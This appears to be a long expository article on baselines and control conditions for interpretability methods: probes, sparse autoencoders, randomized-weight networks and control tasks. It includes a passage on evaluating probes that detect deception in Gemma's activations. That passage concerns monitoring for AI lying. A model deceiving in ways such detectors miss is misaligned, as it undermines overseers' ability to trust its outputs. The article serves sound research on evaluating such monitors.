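# Baselines and control conditions for AI safety and interpretability methods

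## Choosing the comparison that a claim requires

Interpretability and AI safety research produce methods such as detectors that flag lies, tools that break a network's internal state into readable parts, and procedures that change how a model answers. Researchers usually support a new method with a score, which is meaningful only when compared with another score. The second score can come from a simpler method on the same task (a baseline) or from the same experiment with the supposed cause of the result removed (a control condition). Drug trials use both, with the standard treatment as the baseline and the placebo as the control. Which comparison researchers should report depends on the conclusion they want to draw.

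### What the methods measure and change

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a small model, the word "dull" in a film review may have 768 activations at each layer, and their values depend on the words around it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. A high score might indicate a favourable review and a low score an unfavourable one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations, and the model may not use it.

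A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary has to be large because a layer may carry more features than its activations have dimensions, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it has a direction and an activation value on a given input. For example, a latent might be active on Python code and little else.

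Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or by fixing a latent's value. For example, researchers can average a model's activations on requests it refuses, subtract the average on requests it answers, and add the difference to the activations while the model processes a request for a soup recipe. The model may then refuse to give the recipe.

All of these are white-box methods, which need access to a model's weights or activations. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, such as having a second language model read a chat transcript and rate how likely it is that the assistant lied.

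The usual score for a detector is AUROC (some papers write AUC), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a lie detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers at 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

### Baselines, controls, null models and skylines

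A *baseline* is a simpler or established method applied to the same task, and comparing against it shows what the new method adds. A *control condition* is a version of the experiment in which researchers remove or randomize the supposed cause to see what the score would be without it. A *null model* is a network, label set or vector randomized so that it cannot contain what the method is meant to find. In many control conditions, researchers run the method on a null model. A *skyline* is the score of a method that has information the tested method lacks, usually true labels, and researchers use it as a ceiling.

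Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report both a baseline and a skyline for detecting deception from the activations of the open model Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was an existing probe, trained on activations under two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. For the skyline, they trained probes on labelled examples from each test dataset, and these reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The best single probe they could select with new prompts scored 0.721, a modest gain over the baseline, and most of the gap to the skyline remained. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) also used a skyline. It built dictionaries from known labels and treated them as the ideal for SAEs, which learn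 without labels.

Papers often report ablations and baselines in the same table, and the two are easy to confuse. An ablation is the same method with a part removed. For example, a lie detector might average a probe's score over every token of an answer except the last five. Including those five tokens is an ablation because it removes the exclusion, while asking a language model to judge the answer is a baseline. Ablations can show that every part of a method contributes, even if a keyword search would beat the whole method. Interpretability researchers also use "ablation" to mean removing part of the *model*, such as by setting a group of neurons to zero. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the resulting damage with the damage from removing a random group of the same size, which is a control condition.

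### From the claim to the comparison

| Claim | Comparison it needs | What equal scores would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The method is useful | The best cheap rival for the same job | Users can take whichever costs less |
| It reads the model's internals | A rival that sees only the text | The text is enough to produce this score |
| It finds what training put there | The same method on a network with random weights | Architecture and input produce the finding without training |
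| This direction causes the behaviour | Random directions matched in length, at the same layer | Any push of that size has the effect |
| It nearly solves the task | A skyline | This dataset leaves no visible room for improvement |

To count as the "best" in the first row, a rival must be tuned with equal care. The second row affects published work. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four influential probing studies, on geography, Othello board states, truth and user demographics, and computed how well the input text alone predicts what the probes predicted. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

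To use the table, researchers need to state their claim exactly, but the usual wording in interpretability often blurs it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, they can claim that effect under the conditions they tested, but they haven't shown that they found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of attack.

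Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study in which language models did most of the annotation. Of 185 claims from interpretability papers, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports. Most often, the paper described the result of an intervention as a "mechanism" or "the circuit". A more lenient coding lowers the share to 47%, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the share as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Their checklist for authors includes a line for alternative explanations that haven't been ruled out, such as a probe that uses token length instead of the concept, and each alternative listed there requires a comparison that someone still has to run.

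### An invented lie detector

In a hypothetical example, a team trains a linear probe to detect lies from a model's activations and reports an AUROC of 0.95 on 100 held-out answers, half of them lies. A monitor given only the text of the answers scores 0.94. The same probe scores 0.55 when the team shuffles the labels before training and testing it. A supervised skyline, trained on labelled answers from the same source as the test set, scores 0.97.

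Against the shuffled-label probe, the claim that lies are decodable from the activations survives easily. The control did not land exactly on 0.5, but with 100 answers luck alone moves an AUROC by about 0.06 in a typical draw, so 0.55 gives no sign of a fault in the procedure. (With accuracies in place of AUROC, and a suitably matched random task, the difference between the real score and the random-label score is the probe's selectivity.)

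The comparison with the text-only monitor does not support the claim that the probe reads something internal. The probe's lead of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.02 for a score this high on only 100 answers. The result does not show that the probe relies on wording either. To distinguish the two explanations, the team needs test cases in which the text reveals less.

The probe's usefulness depends on how much compute the monitor needs. If the monitor is a large language model that has to process every answer, a probe that matches it with a few thousand multiplications is worth having, and the team should claim that the probe saves compute. If the monitor is a classifier that counts words, there is little reason to use the probe. Combining the two would still help if they err on different answers, but the team would have to test the combination against the monitor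 alone.

The claim that the probe nearly solves the task holds on this dataset, because the probe's AUROC of 0.95 is close to the skyline of 0.97. The skyline also reveals a weakness in the dataset. The text-only monitor scores only 0.03 below this ceiling, so no white-box method could show much of an advantage over it. The probe covers 95% of the distance to the ceiling (0.40 of 0.42) when measured from the shuffled-label score, but only a third (0.01 of 0.03) when measured from the text-only score. Researchers who report such a fraction, for example as performance gap recovered (the share of the distance between a weak floor and a strong ceiling that a method covers), therefore have to say which floor they used.

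The four numbers have no bearing on two of the claims in the table. To find out whether training produced what the probe detects, the team would have to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. To find out whether the probe's direction causes lying, the team would have to compare steering with that direction to steering with random directions of the same length.

### Why beating chance is almost never enough

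A detector that ignores its input scores 0.5. Beating 0.5 therefore shows only that something in the input correlates with the label, and in most datasets many things do, such as length, topic and a few telltale words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same on 100 copies of the network with random weights. At every layer, the pretrained network beat guessing by a wide margin but was not statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the gap widened towards the later layers. A random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled patterns go with praise.

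The paper turns this comparison into a general test. Researchers run the method on *B* null models, count how many score at least as high as the real network, add one, and divide by *B* + 1. The result is a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis were true. With twenty null models, the p-value falls below the customary 0.05 if none scores as high as the real network, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The choice of null model determines which explanation a small p-value rules out. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit anything, and randomizing the weights tests whether training contributed nothing.

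A control can also leave one claim intact while refuting a closely related one. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace in a model's activations, measured through a trained SAE. The trace stood out from ordinary run-to-run variation by about 16 standard deviations, both with the SAE's learned directions and with random directions at the same dictionary size and sparsity. This result leaves intact the claim that fine-tuning leaves a trace, but it would refute a claim that the learned dictionary is what makes the trace visible. The comparison used only one random dictionary, so the paper concludes only that detection does not require the trained one.

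A method may pass its null control and still lack support for the conclusion people care about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a common way of labelling SAE latents, which finds the next token most over-represented when a latent is active and accepts it as the label if it occurs more than four times as often as usual. This method correctly rejected all 16 meaningless latents it was tried on, such as random directions. The paper then removed each accepted latent's contribution from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions got worse on the labelled token than elsewhere. They did for 45% of the accepted latents that could be evaluated, against 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The labels therefore carry causal information, but more than half of those evaluated lack this support as descriptions of what the latent does in the model.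 Some of the failures may reflect an insensitive removal test.

Even for a single claim, the right reference point can move with the data. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of simulated studies, a task simple enough that the best attainable scores are known exactly. A probe for one quantity that the network must infer explained 64% of its variance on familiar data and only 40% after a shift in the data, as if the network's representation had deteriorated. But the ceiling had fallen as well, from 82% to 47%, while the floor, the share predictable from the simplest inputs, had risen from 1% to 9%. Garg's normalized score is

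(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

and it went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, and the network was recovering as much of what remained as before. Outside such a controlled task researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low flatters the probe. The choice of floor is open to abuse too, as the invented lie detector shows, which is a good reason for Garg's rule of fixing both ends from the scientific question, independently of the probe's score.

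## Testing a method on networks with random weights

Researchers can test whether a result depends on what a network learned by replacing its weights with random numbers and running the whole method again. They keep the architecture, data and settings the same, and they retrain whatever the method trains, such as a probe or an SAE, on the random network's activations. Without retraining, a probe fitted to the trained network would fail on the random one merely because the two networks represent the same text in unrelated directions. If the scores from the two networks are close, the method did not need a trained network to reach its score.

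### Saliency maps and the objections to the first test

The control became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient and produces cleaner-looking maps.

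In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of several image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back until all the weights were random. After each step, they measured how similar each saliency map was to the original. They also randomized single layers and, in a separate test, trained networks on shuffled labels. Gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when the whole network was random, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these maps could not help anyone debug a model.

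Some methods gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient by the input image. In their maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues derived an explanation for networks with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges in the image. Consistent with these results, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* later found that methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights.

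Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test images could explain why maps from trained and random networks look similar. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a map may highlight it whether the network is trained or random. They therefore built tasks where the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, which is weaker evidence than a measured similarity, but a clear difference on even one task refutes the claim that the method ignores the model.

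Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in how the test measures change. A common similarity measure for images, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that outputs noise therefore passes with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their good result.

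Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. This argument does not apply once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation failed at that stage too. But guided backpropagation beat several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the classifier. They concluded that researchers should not use the randomization test alone to rank or discard methods.

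### Choosing what to randomize

A method that produces only noise can pass a test that rewards any change. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring each network's explanations for quality and comparing the scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a noise control. The random versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

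| Version | What it preserves | What a higher score for the normal trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at initialization | Architecture and the initial scale of the weights | Training mattered, though perhaps only by changing the scale |
| All weights re-drawn, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Architecture and the trained scale | The learned arrangement of the weights mattered |
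| The same, but with trained embeddings kept | Also the learned token vectors | The layers after the embeddings added something |
| Trained weights with noise inputs | All learned weights after the embeddings, but no token identity | The score depends on the text |

In the noise control, each occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector, so the word "dull" is represented by a different vector each time it appears. This checks that the scoring procedure returns a chance result when its input has no consistent content. It cannot replace a random network, because it keeps the trained weights.

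*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the effect of keeping the trained embeddings when randomizing the other layers. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the share fell to about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end their lead was about 25 times the spread among the 100 random copies. Training had therefore improved how the later layers represented location, but much of the information about location was already in the token embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested the broader claim that training put this information anywhere in the model.

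### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, a larger language model read texts on which the latent was active and wrote a description of the latent. The same model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge which passages had marks on tokens where the latent was active. The automated-interpretability score is the AUROC of these judgements.

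The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random networks also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Random versions of the smallest model had relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed in larger models. The versions with re-drawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the version at initialization did, especially in the size of the SAE's activations. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. A researcher who tests only against initial weights may therefore mistake a difference in scale for a learned feature.

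One common SAE measure is how much of a model's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is useless in this comparison because a random network predicts text very poorly with either.

A different measure did separate the networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and computed the share *p* of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. They then computed the entropy of these shares,

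H = −Σ p log p.

A latent that is active only on "dull" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to ideas that many words can express. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly detected one or a few tokens.

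High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is good, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Its latents were active on scattered tokens that no description could predict. Researchers need both the entropy and the interpretability score, and even then entropy is only a rough proxy for how abstract a latent is.

### What survives random weights

As in the film-review example, random weights scramble words without erasing them, and a short calculation shows why an SAE can still find readable latents. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W outputs

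Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the coefficients stay the same. If one coefficient stands for the token "dull", an SAE trained on the output can still learn a latent for "dull", with a new direction. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, a random two-layer network seemed to make its inputs even easier to express as sparse sums. They did not determine whether random language models mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

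Heap and colleagues cite two earlier findings that trained and random networks differ, and this account fits both. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers, which agrees with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In language, a rare concept often has its own rare word, so a detector for the word looks like a detector for the concept. A chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) depends on the whole position, and no single move in the input identifies it. A random network can pass on the moves, but nothing has trained it to represent the fork in a form that an SAE can find.

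If a method scores the same on trained and random networks, the input, the architecture and the method's own training are enough to produce that score on this data, so the score is not evidence of learned computation. The trained network may still have learned something, and an SAE may still have found more in it than tokens, because two sets of latents can have the same average score and very different contents. To show a difference, researchers need a task whose answer is hard to read from single tokens, or a measure, such as entropy, that responds to what the latents represent.

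### Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model

The random networks of Heap and colleagues test what the language model contributes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what the training of the SAE contributes. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions and adds them up. Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and built three SAEs with frozen random parts:

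- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, with a trained encoder.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights, with trained activation thresholds and a trained decoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* has directions that start random and can move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

On layer 12 of the open model Gemma 2 2B, the reported reconstruction score was 0.79 for the frozen SAEs and 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent. Causal editing copies some latent values from one word to another, for example from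 "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French.

No single frozen SAE achieved all of these results. The detailed scores for one SAE design, BatchTopK, show which version did well on which measure.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
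| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAE did statistically significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The claim that frozen SAEs match trained ones is therefore too strong. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the SAEs perform equally well.

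The frozen SAEs also learn a great deal, because training still adjusts the half that isn't frozen. Interpretability and sparse probing depend on *when* a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn useful activation patterns, so high scores on these two measures are unsurprising, and the frozen encoder is the more relevant control for them. The SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.638 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The average interpretability score for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. Even the frozen decoder in the table uses some information from the trained model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, its reconstruction score was 0.430.

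The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than the limit of 0.8 suggests. A unit vector at that limit equals 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular unit vector, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature. Training can raise this to about 0.6 without breaking the limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a latent has almost no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these tasks.

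The paper's results suggest that letting the directions move helps causal editing. The editing score was 0.56 with fixed, uniformly drawn directions, 0.68 with a cosine limit of 0.95, and 0.73 with a limit of 0.8. Sparse probing hardly benefited, which is consistent with its dependence on the encoder. To test whether learned directions matter, researchers should use the fully frozen decoder as the control and treat the soft-frozen one as a partly trained competing method.

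A separate synthetic test supports the narrower conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues that good scores do not prove an SAE has found the true features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance.

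In a more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Given the frequencies in this setting, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much while missing most of the features. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

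### How many random networks are enough

A single random network may score unusually high or low by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and by luck some of them seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

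The paper's p-value accounts for chance variation in the random networks' scores. It equals (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k of the B random networks score at least as high as the real one. If a researcher runs the method on 99 random networks and none scores that high, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four do, p = 5/100 = 0.05. Adding 1 to both k and B counts the real network too, so p can never be zero. With only one random network, the smallest possible p is 1/2.

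How long the test takes depends on what the researcher has to retrain. Probes train quickly, so 100 random copies are practical. Each SAE in the Gemma and Llama experiments of Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so 99 such SAEs would take about 50 days on that processor. Training 19 would take less than 10 days, and p could still reach 0.05. A researcher who tests every layer also has to correct for the number of layers to avoid repeating the mistake of the salmon analysis.

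The paper applied the test to probes that identify parts of speech from BERT's activations. Only probes on the middle layers scored significantly higher than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and that lead was much smaller than their lead over guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the word, since "the" is an article regardless of what a network has learned.

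Methods that intervene on activations also need this control. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers first learn an alignment between each variable in the algorithm and some part of the activations. They then copy that part from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks. A sufficiently flexible alignment can itself compute much of what researchers then attribute to the network. A fair control therefore requires fitting a new alignment on each random network, with the same flexibility and amount of data as on the real one.

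## Testing a probe on random labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than how the model represents the property. If a layer's activations identify each word, a large enough probe can memorize which words are nouns, even if the model never grouped nouns together. Researchers can test a probe on a network with random weights to measure how much the model's training contributed to the score. To measure how much the probe can learn by itself, they keep the trained network and replace the labels with random ones.

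### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this test on ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. The real task was to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. They built a matching *control task* in three steps:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
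2. For each word, draw one of the 45 labels at random, using the label frequencies of the real task.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.

In the real task, "run" is a verb in some sentences and a noun in others. The control task assigns each word one random label, so "run" might be labeled "preposition" in every sentence. These labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorize one for each word. It can still do well on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training data. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that occur in the training data, plus whatever it gains by guessing on the others.

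Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical dependencies. In "dogs chase cats", for example, "dogs" depends on "chase". Each word's label is a position in the sentence, so they randomly chose one of three rules for each word: it always points to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

The table gives some of their results in percent, with selectivity as the real accuracy minus the control accuracy.

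| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

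Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real parts of speech and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo because the same probe does almost as well on labels that ELMo cannot have learned. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorized many of the real labels, but it doesn't prove that the probe did.

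Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, slightly lowered the selectivity of the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers. It raised the selectivity of the bilinear probe, which compares two words' activations through a learned matrix. The paper's text gives 16.7 as that probe's default selectivity, but its table shows 6.6 by default and 16.7 with dropout.

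Selectivity can also change how researchers rank a model's layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0) because control accuracy was lower there (65.2% to 71.2%). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. This would explain the first layer's small lead in accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. For dependencies with the bilinear probe, the first layer led on both accuracy (89.7% to 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 to 6.2).

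### Structured labels and plain shuffling

As a simpler control, many researchers shuffle the labels across all examples. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border, then repeated the training on ten random permutations of the labels. The probes scored 81 to 87% on the real labels and 49 to 52% on the shuffled ones.

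Plain shuffling cannot measure a probe's capacity to memorize, because shuffled labels don't depend on the input and even a probe that memorizes every training example can only guess on new ones. Selectivity is then little more than accuracy minus chance. Shuffling can still reveal faults, such as choosing a layer by its test score or using unbalanced labels, which let a probe score well by always guessing the more common one. A structured control task instead tests whether the probe reached its score by memorizing an arbitrary label for each word.

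A control task differs from a plain shuffle only if the items that carry the random labels recur in the test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in an image benchmark a fixed random answer letter and described this as a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang. If each question supplies only one example, no probe can predict the letters of held-out questions better than chance, and the control amounts to a plain shuffle. The reported selectivity, above 25 points at one position in the model's processing and below 10 at another, would then measure how far each probe beat guessing.

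Researchers can also shuffle labels in a way that preserves one suspected shortcut. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), models tracked a changing state through a sequence, such as whether a count was odd or even. The control swapped whole lists of labels between sequences, which kept any link between label and position. In a bracket-matching task, the real probes reached 100% accuracy. The control probes stayed at about 24%, the accuracy available from position alone, so position cannot explain the real probes' result.

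A control can also show that a measure is too lenient. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes on a task about the colours of objects and counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's ten best guesses, although there were only about eight colours. The probe on one Llama model scored 0.824 on the real labels and 0.882 on the control labels, and in all six models the control score matched or beat the real one. The comparison prevented six false claims that the colour was decodable. But it is weak evidence that the colour is absent, because a probe can do well on this measure by listing the colours without using the input.

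### Information and the size of the probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to preferring a weaker probe. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's expected log loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so each probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. From this point of view, it makes no difference whether the probe extracted the property or learned the task.

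They also point out that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the training label for each known word and the most common label for any other. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. As an alternative control, they replace each contextual activation vector R with a vector c(R) that depends only on the word, and calculate how much information about the label T is gained from context, I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). For English parts of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the label remained with BERT's activations and 0.39 bits with ordinary word vectors. The gain of 0.16 bits is 4.4% of the initial 3.61 bits. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is randomized.

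The best reply to the objection comes from another result in the same paper. If no two inputs produce the same activations, BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about English and nothing about BERT. Models and layers differ in how easily a probe can extract a property, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers need a rigorous measure of this. Researchers should use the strongest probe they can train when claiming that information is present, but to claim that a model makes a property easy to extract, they also have to measure how hard extraction is, which selectivity does only crudely.

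### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the length of a message. Suppose that two people have the same activations, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block without using a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until all S blocks have been sent. The total length is

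L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed from i = 1 to S − 1,

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The term pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block. A label with a predicted probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 costs four. If a probe can learn the property from few examples, most blocks are cheap and the message is short.

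A probe with two hidden layers, trained on ELMo's word embeddings, scored 93.7% on the real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random control labels, so the random labels looked better represented when judged by accuracy. The message lengths were 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while message length always ranked them correctly. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. This version also removed unneeded units, leaving 33 and 49 in the two hidden layers for the real labels, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

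The messages for ELMo's first and second contextual layers took 96 and 115 kilobits, so the first layer ranks ahead again, contrary to the ranking by selectivity. If the first layer makes words easier to identify, its message gets shorter but its selectivity falls. Researchers comparing layers therefore have to decide whether word identity counts as part of the property or as a shortcut. An easily extracted shortcut also shortens the message, so a short message doesn't show which property the probe uses.

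### Does the control measure only the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenged the assumption that any success on random labels comes from the probe. Instead of adding a classifier to the language model GPT-2, they trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, to make the model itself output the part of speech. They compared this probe with two ordinary ones, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights.

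| Probe | Real labels, trained model | Control labels, trained model | Selectivity | Control labels, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

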